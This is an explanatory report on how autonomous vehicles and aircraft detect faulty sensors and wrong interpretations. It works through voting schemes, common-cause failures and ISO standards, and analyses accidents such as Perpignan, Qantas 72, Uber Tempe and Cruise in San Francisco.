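# Detecting wrong interpretations in autonomous systems: why sensor voting is not enough

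## What does an autonomous system infer from its sensors, and when is the inference faulty?

An autonomous system is a machine that acts in its surroundings with little or no human help, such as a self-driving car, an aircraft autopilot or a delivery robot. It takes readings from its sensors (an airspeed, a camera image, a radar return), interprets them, predicts what will happen next and acts on the result. Engineers have dependable ways to catch a sensor that gives bad readings. The main one is voting, in which the system compares several redundant sensors and follows the majority or the middle value. But a car whose sensors all work perfectly can still mistake a road sign for another vehicle, or expect a pedestrian to wait when the pedestrian is about to step out.

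Errors like these lie in the system's *interpretation* of its readings. Interpretation covers *comprehension*, which is judging what a thing is, what it is doing and how it relates to other things, and *projection*, which is forecasting how the scene will develop. Detecting a wrong interpretation while the machine is running is much harder than detecting a bad sensor, and most work on it comes from self-driving cars and aviation.

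### From readings to a plan

Suppose a self-driving car is following a cyclist down a city street. The cyclist is riding close to the kerb, and thirty metres further on a parked van blocks the way. A human driver would expect the cyclist to swing out around the van. To predict this, the car's software has to perform several tasks in sequence.

*From SLAM to Situational Awareness* (Bavle, Sanchez-Lopez and colleagues, 2021), a survey of robotics, lists what each sensor measures. A camera records visible light, a lidar (a laser scanner) measures the distance and angle of points in the scene, and a radar measures the distance, angle and speed of objects. The system must still infer from these measurements that an object is, for example, a cyclist. The line between measuring and inferring is not perfectly sharp even at this stage, since a lidar's distances follow from a well-understood physical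 model, whereas getting depth from a camera's pixels takes elaborate algorithms.

The next step is object detection. Software, now usually a neural network, picks out a patch of the image or a cluster of lidar points, draws a box around it and labels it "cyclist", normally with a confidence score. The sensors measured the positions of the points, and the software inferred that the points belong to one object and that the object is a cyclist.

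A tracker then links detections over time. It matches the cyclist in this image to the cyclist in the last one, and estimates a speed and heading from the sequence. Radar measures speed directly, but only speed towards or away from the car, so the tracker has to estimate the sideways drift that would show that the cyclist is swinging around the van.

The results go into the *world model*, the system's internal record of its surroundings. It also holds the map, the lanes, the car's own position and relations between things, such as the van being in the cyclist's path. Calling the van "parked" is also an inference, because the sensors measured a speed of zero, which fits a van waiting in traffic just as well.

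The software uses the world model to produce a forecast, often as several possible paths with a probability for each, such as 70% that the cyclist swings out and 30% that the cyclist brakes behind the van. No sensor has measured any of this, because it hasn't happened yet. The forecast can be wrong even when every earlier step was right. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a car turning right at a T-junction. Its cameras and software correctly detected and tracked a pedestrian, but the software did not predict that the pedestrian would cross. The car did not slow down, and the human driver took over.

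The last step is to plan whether to drop back or overtake with plenty of room. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) sets out a general design in which the system carries out only the first action of its plan, then takes new readings and repeats the whole cycle. A wrong interpretation may therefore last a fraction of a second and do no harm, or it may survive many cycles if its cause persists. During any one cycle the planner works from the world model and the forecast, so even a flawless planner will steer into a cyclist who is missing from the world model.

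### Endsley's three levels

Researchers who studied pilots drew much the same distinctions before there were self-driving cars. In the late 1980s Mica Endsley, an American specialist in human factors, defined *situation awareness* as having three levels: perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A fighter pilot perceives several aircraft, comprehends their aim from their formation, and projects how they will attack. A novice may see the same aircraft as a veteran but fail to comprehend what they mean together.

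Engineers have since applied the scheme to machines. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, illustrate the second level with two stretches of road that look equally free to the sensors but differ in what the free space means. One is a motorway lane beside a traffic jam, which the car may use. The other runs between a school and a waiting school bus just after lessons have ended. Children may run out from between the parked cars there, so the legal speed may be too fast. Whether it is a weekday or a holiday matters too.

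Naming an object counts as comprehension here, because a label can be wrong even when every reading behind it is right, so checking the readings will not expose the error. The same is true of a tracker's inference that two detections are one cyclist. Naming lies on the border between perception and comprehension, so it is understandable that Ullrich and colleagues put object detection and tracking at the first level, perception, while Bavle and colleagues put object detection under comprehension.

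*Humanoid Factors* (2026), which applies Endsley's scheme to humanoid robots, also argues that each level needs its own kind of verification. For perception, one can count how many of the reported objects are real and how many of the real objects the system reported. Comprehension requires a check on meaning. For projection, the test is how far ahead the forecasts remain accurate and whether they are calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. A single outcome therefore seldom proves a forecast wrong. If the cyclist brakes behind the van after all, a 30% forecast of braking may still have been good, although a 0% forecast was wrong.

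Endsley also listed the types of error people make at each level. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces the list for use in hospitals. The right-hand column below applies it to the cyclist.

| Level | Endsley's type of error | A possible counterpart in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Data not available | A lorry hides the cyclist from every sensor |
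| Perception | Data hard to discriminate or detect | Low sun washes out the camera image |
| Perception | Failure to monitor or observe data | The software skips part of the image to save computing time |
| Perception | Misperception of data | A timing slip pairs a correct lidar distance with the wrong image |
| Perception | Memory loss | The tracker deletes the cyclist after a second out of sight |
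| Comprehension | Missing or incomplete mental model | The detector has no category for a cargo bike |
| Comprehension | Use of the wrong mental model | The software treats the cyclist as a pedestrian |
| Comprehension | Over-reliance on default values | The software assumes that every stationary van is parked |
| Projection | Missing or incomplete mental model | The forecast takes no account of how cyclists pass obstacles |
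| Projection | Over-projection of current trends | The forecast extends the cyclist's straight path through the van |

The fit is loose in places. A tracker that deletes an object is following a programmed rule, which is not much like forgetting. But the last row describes a real weakness of simple forecasting methods, and the list is a useful reminder that an interpretation can also be faulty because it leaves something out.

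The levels also depend on each other. A wrong label usually leads to a wrong forecast, since pedestrians and cyclists move differently. Ullrich and colleagues add that later levels increasingly influence earlier ones, as newer systems use their understanding of the situation to decide where to look, and the car's own plan can affect its forecast of what others will do. They warn that such circular reasoning can produce undesirable behaviour even when every value passed between the modules is permissible.

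### Faults, errors, failures and insufficiencies

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors never lead to a failure.

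*Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) illustrates the difference between a fault, an error and a failure with an AND gate, a circuit that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If one input is stuck at 0, the gate has a fault, but its output is still correct whenever it should be 0. When both inputs should be 1, the gate wrongly outputs 0, which is an error. A failure follows only if the error leads the system to make a wrong decision.

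*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows another standard vocabulary, in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the form that the error takes in the software, so the error comes before the fault. The rest of this report uses the order of Avizienis and colleagues, from fault to error to failure.

In their terms, a wrong interpretation is an error in the world model or the forecast, and it may or may not lead to a failure. If the car labels the cyclist a pedestrian and then turns off into a side street, the error causes no failure. The fault behind the error is harder to identify. Perhaps the training data included too few cargo bikes, but nothing has broken and the code is running exactly as its programmers wrote it.

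Road vehicle standards address malfunctions and design limitations separately. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether a component fails at random or the hardware or software design contains a mistake. It assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended, which may not be true of a system that has to interpret its surroundings. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), therefore covers *functional insufficiencies*, cases in which every part works as built but the design cannot handle the situation.

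A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. The first is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for; for example, a system cannot handle an uncommon road sign properly if the specification left that sign out. The second is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range or a classifier's poor accuracy. Either kind has an effect only when a *triggering condition* in the scene activates it. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the weakness in the system's perception.

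ISO concedes that this could be read as a special sort of design fault, but separates the two because the remedies differ. Engineers can use error-correcting codes against flipped bits in memory and watchdog timers against frozen programs, because it is clear what the right behaviour would have been. These methods can't detect that a classifier lacks a category. ISO 21448 instead calls on manufacturers to search for triggering conditions, test large numbers of scenarios and monitor vehicles in service. Manufacturers can also restrict the *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions, such as road type and weather, for which they designed the system. ISO had a second edition at the working-draft stage in July 2026, so the details may change.

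Insufficiencies seem to be more common than faults in practice. Fu and colleagues analysed more than 2,500 disengagements (when automated driving ended and a human took over) that companies testing self-driving cars reported to California for 2021. Functional insufficiencies caused five times as many of them as faults did. The ratio is rough because, as Fu and colleagues point out, companies describe causes in very different detail. It also comes from test vehicles of several years ago. Some of the insufficiencies in the study are not wrong interpretations, such as a planned path that the car physically cannot follow. An ordinary fault can also cause a wrong interpretation, as when a failing camera makes the cyclist disappear from the world model.

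### Detecting an error and identifying it

A *monitor* is a component that runs beside the main system and reports when that system's output is probably wrong. It can do *detection*, which means establishing that something is wrong, and *identification*, which means establishing what is wrong. If two airspeed sensors disagree, a monitor can detect an error but can't tell from the disagreement alone which sensor is bad. Likewise, if the cyclist suddenly appears a metre to the left of the forecast position, something was wrong, but the error could be in the forecast, the label, the track or the latest lidar reading.

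Detecting a fault is often enough for a cautious response, such as slowing down. A more precise response requires identifying what is at fault. If it is the lidar, the car should disregard the lidar and keep the interpretation, whereas a faulty interpretation should be revised to fit the lidar data.

Monitors make mistakes of their own. A *missed detection* is a wrong interpretation on which the monitor raises no alarm, and a *false alarm* is an alarm about an interpretation that was right. Engineers state both as rates:

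- missed-detection rate = wrong interpretations without an alarm ÷ all wrong interpretations
- false-alarm rate = right interpretations with an alarm ÷ all right interpretations

Most monitors compute a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but adds false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. A car that brakes hard on a false alarm may cause a collision behind it. False alarms can also far outnumber genuine ones when errors are rare. Suppose one interpretation in 10,000 is wrong, and a monitor has missed-detection and false-alarm rates of 1% each, which makes it 99% accurate. Among a million interpretations, 100 are wrong, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises an alarm on 9,999 of the 999,900 that are right, so only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

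Calculating either rate requires knowing which interpretations were right. In testing, people can label recorded scenes afterwards, and in a simulator the true scene is known by construction. ISO notes that a complete and objective scene exists only in simulation, and that what a vehicle or a human driver perceives is "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous". A monitor in a moving car has no true scene to compare with the world model, so it can only check the model against further readings and inferences, which may share the original mistake.

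## How does voting reject a faulty sensor, and when does it fail?

The usual way to check a sensor's reading is to compare it with another sensor's. With only two airspeed sensors, though, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. If one reads 250 knots and the other 180, the first may be reading 70 knots too high or the second 70 knots too low.

Suppose a third sensor shows 252. If the true speed is about 250, one sensor has failed. If it is 180, two sensors have failed and given nearly the same wrong number. That is far less likely, so the system can disregard the 180 and carry on. Sailors who had to rely on clocks to find their longitude had an adage that advised taking one or three chronometers to sea, but never two.

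Some aircraft systems detect that two sensors disagree but leave the pilots to work out which one is wrong. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* quotes the alert conditions for that aircraft from the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau. A warning appears on both pilots' displays when the left and right airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots for at least 5 seconds. A similar warning appears when the two sides' values for the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air, differ by more than 10 degrees for at least 10 seconds. In one incident that the BEA investigated, the airspeed warning came on as the captain was raising the nose for take-off. The crew in effect took a vote among three readings, and quickly saw that the right display was at fault because the left display and a separate standby indicator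 agreed.

### Voting rules

The simplest rule is the majority vote. Three identical circuits do the same calculation, and a voter outputs whatever at least two of them produce. Engineers call this *triple modular redundancy*, and it dates to a Czechoslovak computer of the 1950s. It suits digital outputs, where working circuits produce exactly the same result.

Two healthy airspeed sensors rarely match exactly, so a rule that looked for identical values would often find no majority. A common alternative is to use the middle value. If three sensors read 250, 252 and 180 knots, the middle value is 250, while the mean is about 227, which is more than 20 knots too low. If the faulty reading falls to zero, the mean drops to 167 but the middle value stays at 250. A single faulty sensor cannot push the middle value outside the range between the two healthy readings.

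Middle-value selection gives the system a usable number but doesn't identify the faulty sensor. To find it, the system compares each reading with the middle value and checks whether the difference exceeds a threshold. If every healthy sensor is accurate to within 3 knots, two of them can differ by up to 6 knots, so a threshold of 4 knots would sometimes reject a healthy sensor. A threshold of 40 knots would leave a badly drifting sensor in the vote for a long time.

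Most systems also have a *persistence timer*, which requires the difference to last for a while before the system acts on it, so that a healthy sensor isn't rejected when a gust or an electrical disturbance throws it off for a moment. *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) on an accident to an Airbus A330, describes how the A330's flight computers did this. They compared three angle-of-attack values 25 times a second. If one of them differed from the middle value by more than the threshold for over a second, the computers ignored its source for the rest of the flight.

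Thresholds and timers involve the same tradeoff between missed detections and false alarms as any other monitor. Rejecting a sensor also leaves only two. If those two later disagree, the system can detect the error but can't identify which sensor is faulty.

### How much the third sensor helps

Suppose each sensor has probability p of failing during a flight, and that failures are independent, meaning that one sensor's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. A two-out-of-three vote gives a wrong result if at least two sensors fail.

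- Exactly two fail. There are three possible pairs, and for each the probability is p × p × (1 − p), which makes 3p²(1 − p) in total.
- All three fail, with probability p³.

The vote therefore fails with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 0.01, this is 0.000297 + 0.000001, or about 0.0003, so the vote is over thirty times less likely to fail than a single sensor.

The formula slightly overstates the chance that middle-value voting fails, because the middle value is still right when one failed sensor reads far too low and another far too high. It also understates the risk by treating the voter itself as perfect. A voter that failed with probability 0.001 would raise the total failure probability to about 0.0013 and cancel much of the benefit. Designers usually keep the voter much simpler than the parts it compares to reduce this risk. A few systems, such as the computer that guided the Saturn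 rockets, had three voters as well.

Independence is the assumption that matters most. In a *common-cause failure*, several redundant parts fail together for one reason, such as ice, a power cut or the same mistake in every copy of a program. Suppose that each sensor still fails with probability 0.01, but that 10% of these failures have a cause that disables all three sensors at once. (Engineers call this share the beta factor.) The calculation then has two parts:

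- The common cause strikes with probability 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the vote fails.
- If it doesn't strike, each sensor can still fail separately, with probability 0.009. Two or more do so with probability 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³, or about 0.00024.

The total is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00024, or about 0.0012. A common-cause share of only a tenth has made the vote four times less reliable, and it now accounts for about 80% of the failures. Extra sensors do almost nothing about it:

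| Number of sensors | Probability of a wrong result, all failures independent | Probability with a 10% common-cause share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |

If failures are independent, going from three sensors to five makes a wrong vote about thirty times less likely, but with the common cause, that probability can't fall below 0.001 no matter how many sensors the designer adds. The 10% share is only an illustration. The true share for a given set of sensors is hard to know in advance because the common causes that matter are often ones nobody thought of.

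### Parts that send conflicting values

So far we have assumed a single voter that receives one value from each sensor. Aircraft often have several computers that each take their own vote and must reach the same result. A faulty part may send 250 to one computer and 180 to another, for instance because a weak electrical signal falls on the border between a 0 and a 1. Engineers call this a *Byzantine fault*, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger even though some are traitors.

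Three computers are not enough to handle even one such fault. Suppose computer A sends its reading to B and C, which then exchange the values they received. B received 250 from A, but C reports 180. A may have sent conflicting values, or C may be faulty and have garbled a correct one. B's evidence is the same in both cases. If C is faulty, B should accept 250. If A is faulty, B and C need to settle on a common value, but any rule that makes B choose 250 would also make C choose 180.

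A fourth computer, D, resolves this. If C is faulty, B receives 250 from A and D, and 180 only from C. If A is faulty, B, C and D all work correctly, and after exchanging messages they have the same three reports, so any fixed rule gives them the same result. That result may not be the true airspeed, but the computers won't work against each other.

In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that a system needs 3f + 1 parts to tolerate f faulty ones that may send conflicting values, so four parts for one fault and seven for two. An ordinary majority needs only 2f + 1. The higher number applies when a faulty part can misreport what others sent. Digital signatures that prevent this reduce the number needed.

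### Intervals, and calculations in place of sensors

Middle-value voting treats all the sensors as equally precise. In 1984 Keith Marzullo described a method that accounts for differences in precision. Each sensor supplies an interval that should contain the true value, and the method finds the range that the largest number of intervals share. If three sensors give 10 ± 2, 12 ± 1 and 11 ± 1, their intervals are 8 to 12, 11 to 13 and 10 to 12. All three contain the range from 11 to 12, so the method returns that range. If the third sensor instead gave 14 to 15, no range would fit all three, and the method would still return 11 to 12 because the first two intervals share it.

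The result is a range whose width shows how uncertain the answer is, and a precise sensor narrows that range more than a crude one. Computers on the internet set their clocks with a descendant of this method. The method depends on accurate error margins, however. A sensor with a margin of ± 1 that is off by 3 counts as faulty, and if most sensors have margins that are too small, the method can produce a narrow range that excludes the true value.

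When a spare sensor is too heavy or too expensive, a calculation can sometimes take its place, which is called *analytical redundancy*. For example, a car's gyroscope measures how fast the car is turning, but a computer can also calculate this from the wheel speeds, since the outer wheels travel further in a bend. If the right rear wheel moves at 10.3 metres per second, the left at 10.0, and they are 1.5 metres apart, then the car is turning left at 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second. If the gyroscope shows zero at that moment, it is probably broken. The calculation assumes that the wheels aren't slipping, so on ice a disagreement might mean only that they are.

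Satellite navigation receivers use the same idea to check the signals they receive. A receiver must calculate four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from four satellites. With a fifth, it has one more equation than unknowns, and if no position fits all five signals, at least one is bad. With a sixth, it can leave out each signal in turn and look for the one whose removal makes the other five consistent. As with the airspeed sensors, detecting a fault takes one spare and identifying its source takes two.

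### Two frozen sensors that agreed

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operating as XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The crew were running checks before the airline returned the leased aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand. *Hands across the sea*, by two BEA investigators (David and Sartorius, 2011), reports that three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without first covering the angle-of-attack sensors, although the procedure required it. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze during the cruise.

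The two sensors were on opposite sides of the fuselage, which helps against local damage, but the rinse reached both sides. Albright (2016), who reproduces much of the BEA's report, says they stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which was about right for an aircraft in cruise. A comparison could not detect the fault when the sensors froze, because all three still agreed with one another and with the true angle.

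The angle of attack changed when the crew slowed the aircraft to about 100 knots, at roughly 3,000 feet, to demonstrate its automatic protection against stalling. A wing stalls, meaning that it loses much of its lift, when this angle becomes too high. If the true local angle had reached 15 degrees, the three values would have been 3.8, 4.2 and 15. The middle value would have been 4.2, and the only outlier would have been the correct sensor. A two-out-of-three vote cannot correct for two faulty sensors that agree. The protection never activated, and the crew waited for it while the aircraft slowed to its stall speed.

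The stall warning did sound, so investigators concluded that the third sensor was working. By the time it sounded, the automatic trim had moved the tailplane fully nose-up. When the captain applied full thrust, the nose rose further than the controls could counter, and the aircraft struck the water about a minute after the first warning. The BEA also blamed the improvised check and the crew's lack of training for this kind of flight.

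Analytical redundancy had provided another sign of the fault. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. Albright's extracts from the report show that the two figures diverged and a message appeared with an instruction to check the weight, but nobody noticed it. The calculation from different data had revealed an error that triggered no alarm in the sensor comparison, although the message did not identify two frozen sensors as the cause.

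Much the same fault recurred in 2014 on a Lufthansa A321 that had taken off from Bilbao in rain. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, one sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees and a second stuck at 4.6 a minute later. This time the protection activated when it shouldn't have and pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the third air data unit, but that made no difference. The aircraft lost 4,000 feet before they regained control. BFU (2015), the German investigators' interim report, adds that the crew could not stop the protection with normal use of the stick until they had switched off two of the three units. EASA (2012), an emergency procedure from Europe's aviation safety agency, had already instructed pilots with blocked sensors to keep one unit on and turn two off, which removes the vote in case the majority is wrong.

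Voting can still detect a fault with a common cause if the fault makes the sensors disagree. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an A330, over the Atlantic in 2009. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the BEA's final report, explains that the various sources produced unreliable speeds, and that the flight control system rejected the data and disconnected the autopilot, as its designers had intended. The system detected the fault but had no reliable airspeed left to use. The pilots had to fly without one, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

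### A single faulty unit that got through

On Qantas flight 72, the majority of the air data units were right throughout. The A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when one of its three units began to send brief, wildly wrong values. Some gave an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees, when the true figure was about 2. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another.

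A plain middle-value vote would have ignored them, and the A330's computers did use the middle value for most quantities. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way and outvote the left one. On a test flight in December 1991 the two right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong together, and the computers rejected the correct unit on the left. Airbus redesigned the procedure, which then worked as follows:

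1. The computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how fast that average could change.
2. If either sensor strayed too far from the middle of all three values, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the deviation lasted more than 1 second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they took one fresh average of sensors 1 and 2, with no limit on the change and no comparison with the middle value.

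Airbus included the last step because it considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could safely fly on a stored value during a manoeuvre. The step works for a single short spike, which has ended by then, and for a lasting fault, because the computers have already rejected the unit. It fails if a spike shorter than a second is followed by another that is present 1.2 seconds after the first began, because the computers then accept the second spike as valid.

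On flight 72, the new average was about 26 degrees, halfway between 50.6 and 2.3. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down sharply, and for nearly two seconds the pilots' stick had no effect. The nose dropped again less than three minutes later. The two dives injured nine of the 12 crew and at least 110 of the 303 passengers, many of whom weren't wearing seat belts.

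The persistence timer had protected the faulty unit. It exists to keep a healthy sensor in the vote through a brief disturbance, and no spike in the angle of attack lasted long enough to trigger a rejection. The aircraft did detect that something was wrong, but it misidentified the cause. Each flight computer had two channels that checked one another, and since these sampled the spikes at slightly different moments, they calculated different positions for the elevators, the surfaces that raise and lower the nose. The system therefore took control of the elevators away from the first computer and gave it to the second, which used the same procedure on the same bad data. Separate teams had written the software for the two channels, but from one specification, so both followed the flawed procedure. (Whether separately built software makes separate mistakes is a larger question, which also arises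 for neural networks.)

Airbus had concluded in its safety assessment that the procedure could handle spikes from a single unit. The only dangerous case it listed was two units giving wrong values at the same time, which it judged "extremely improbable", at less than one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus had identified the same case earlier for the A320, the type that crashed at Perpignan. The two estimates can't be compared directly with the accidents, because the calculation covered failures of the air data units, and at Perpignan the sensors feeding those units froze. Still, an estimate based on how each unit can break leaves out causes such as a badly done rinse.

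Voting is still a sound method. The A330 and its sister type, the A340, flew more than 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009, and the ATSB knew of no other case in which spikes from one unit had caused an unwanted dive. Airbus could also correct the procedure once it knew about the flaw, because the right output for any set of three angles was always clear.

### Shared faults in a car's sensors

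Self-driving cars usually combine cameras, lidar and radar instead of using three copies of one sensor. This should make common-cause failures rarer, since darkness can stop a camera from working but doesn't affect a radar. But different types of sensor still share some weaknesses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on faults in all three types and sorts the faults by origin into five groups: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and a "synergistic" group for combinations of these.

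Several of the causes they list affect more than one type of sensor. Fog, rain and snow scatter both visible light and laser pulses, so a camera and a lidar can deteriorate together. Bad weather affects radar much less, although water or dust on its cover also weakens its signal. Heat can shift the calibration of both lidar and radar. Vibration can move a sensor slightly on its mounting. If the sensors' clocks fall out of step, each may deliver good data about a slightly different moment.

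Bad weather could produce a vote like the one at Perpignan. In thick fog, the camera and the lidar may both miss a stopped lorry that the radar detects. A two-out-of-three vote would then wrongly conclude that the road is empty. Always trusting the radar in fog would cause false alarms, because radar also produces false echoes from reflections.

Researchers know less about such combinations than about single faults. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier studies mostly looked at one type of sensor or one condition at a time, and that nobody had systematically catalogued how different faults interact. Partial exceptions included a test framework that introduces camera and lidar faults with the same environmental cause, and a benchmark that adds noise to both sensors' data at once. To help fill the gap, they released software with 94 routines that add artificial faults to recorded sensor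 data, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each altered frame is labelled with the type and severity of the fault, so a developer can measure whether a monitor detects it. Artificial faults can't show how often real ones coincide, and the common-cause calculation depends on that frequency.

They also note that *sensor fusion*, the merging of data from several sensors into one picture, can hide a fault. Modern fusion methods can keep the car's perception working by giving less weight to a deteriorating sensor, but they don't identify which sensor is faulty or why. The car may then keep driving with less redundancy than its designers assumed, like an aircraft that has silently rejected one of its three air data units.

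### What voting assumes

Voting on readings depends on four assumptions, all of which are harder to satisfy when the vote is on interpretations:

1. The sensors measure one shared quantity. Three airspeeds in knots are directly comparable. The A330's angle-of-attack sensors met this condition only approximately, because in a sideslip the air reaches the two sides of the fuselage at different angles. A camera image and a radar echo don't meet it until software has converted both into something comparable, such as the distance to an object.
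2. The designers know how far healthy sensors can differ, and for how long. Without a known tolerance there is no principled place to set the threshold or the timer.
3. Faults are mostly independent. They needn't be entirely so, but the common-cause share soon becomes the limit on what the vote can achieve.
4. Most of the sensors are right at any given moment. If each were wrong 60% of the time, independently of the others and with the same wrong answer, a vote of three would be wrong about 65% of the time, which is worse than using one sensor. The vote can't confirm that this condition holds, because two wrong sensors that agree give it the same evidence as two right ones.

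## What happens when the readings are right and the interpretation is wrong?

At Perpignan and on Qantas flight 72, the flight computers received some wrong values. In some self-driving car accidents, nobody reported a faulty sensor, but the software misinterpreted the readings.

### Uber, Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking from left to right, far from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel.

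The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the system's data. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away, and the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system reported no sensor failure during the trip. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the labels the software gave her and where it expected her to go. The first label came from the radar and the rest from the lidar.

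| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (an unknown object) | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
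| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software based each forecast on the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the system had already detected it, and on a goal that came with its label. For an object labelled as a vehicle or a bicycle, the goal was normally to follow its lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the history. That left it with a single position, which is not enough to calculate a speed, so it usually treated the object as stationary. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, a short history built up again, but now the goal applied as well, and the software predicted that she would travel up the road in the left lane.

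Neither forecast described a person walking across the road. The lanes were about four metres wide, and someone walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses that distance in three seconds, so an unbroken history would have shown her sideways movement clearly. (Uber later changed the software to keep the history when a label changes.)

The software applied the wrong label, which is a failure of comprehension, and this led to the wrong forecasts. Even the right label might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict their path by extending their measured movement, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Under ISO 21448, that omission is an insufficiency of specification, and the triggering condition was a person crossing away from a crosswalk.

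A sensor vote could not have helped, since the radar and the lidar agreed, correctly, that something was there. A vote among the successive labels would not have produced "pedestrian" either, because the software never used that label. Uber had designed the system to hand control back to the operator immediately if a sensor failed, or even if it had trouble recording data, but more than four seconds of changing labels did not trigger a handover.

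For much of that time, the car could still have stopped before the impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how abruptly it could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any processing delay. The car was still nearly 50 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds beforehand, when the software forecast a bicycle travelling up the left lane. By the time the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

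The system then delayed braking for one more second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The extra second gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. According to the NTSB's final report, the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

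### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi drove through a junction in San Francisco alongside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian had just crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which also hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

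Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash, and Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined Exponent's report with a law firm's into a single timeline. Cruise commissioned both reports and parts of Exponent's are redacted, so Koopman recommends assuming that they show the company in the best possible light.

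Cruise said in its summary that the robotaxi had correctly detected, labelled and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before they collided. The first failure was in projecting what would happen next, because the software did not account for a possible collision between the two. Its forecasts were consistent with one 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi itself hit the pedestrian. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 1.9 seconds after that point.

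Two seconds before impact, the robotaxi's software lost track of her, although she was only a few feet away, and it tracked her only intermittently after that. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 21.5 feet ahead of the car. The software commanded braking about half a second later, when it detected something unidentified in the space in front of the car. Exponent calculated that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the collision, whereas Cruise's summary describes it as unavoidable.

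The next error led to the dragging. The front bumper hit the pedestrian, but the collision-detection software classified the impact as a side impact. This triggered a pullover to the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in that lane. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again a twentieth of a second later.

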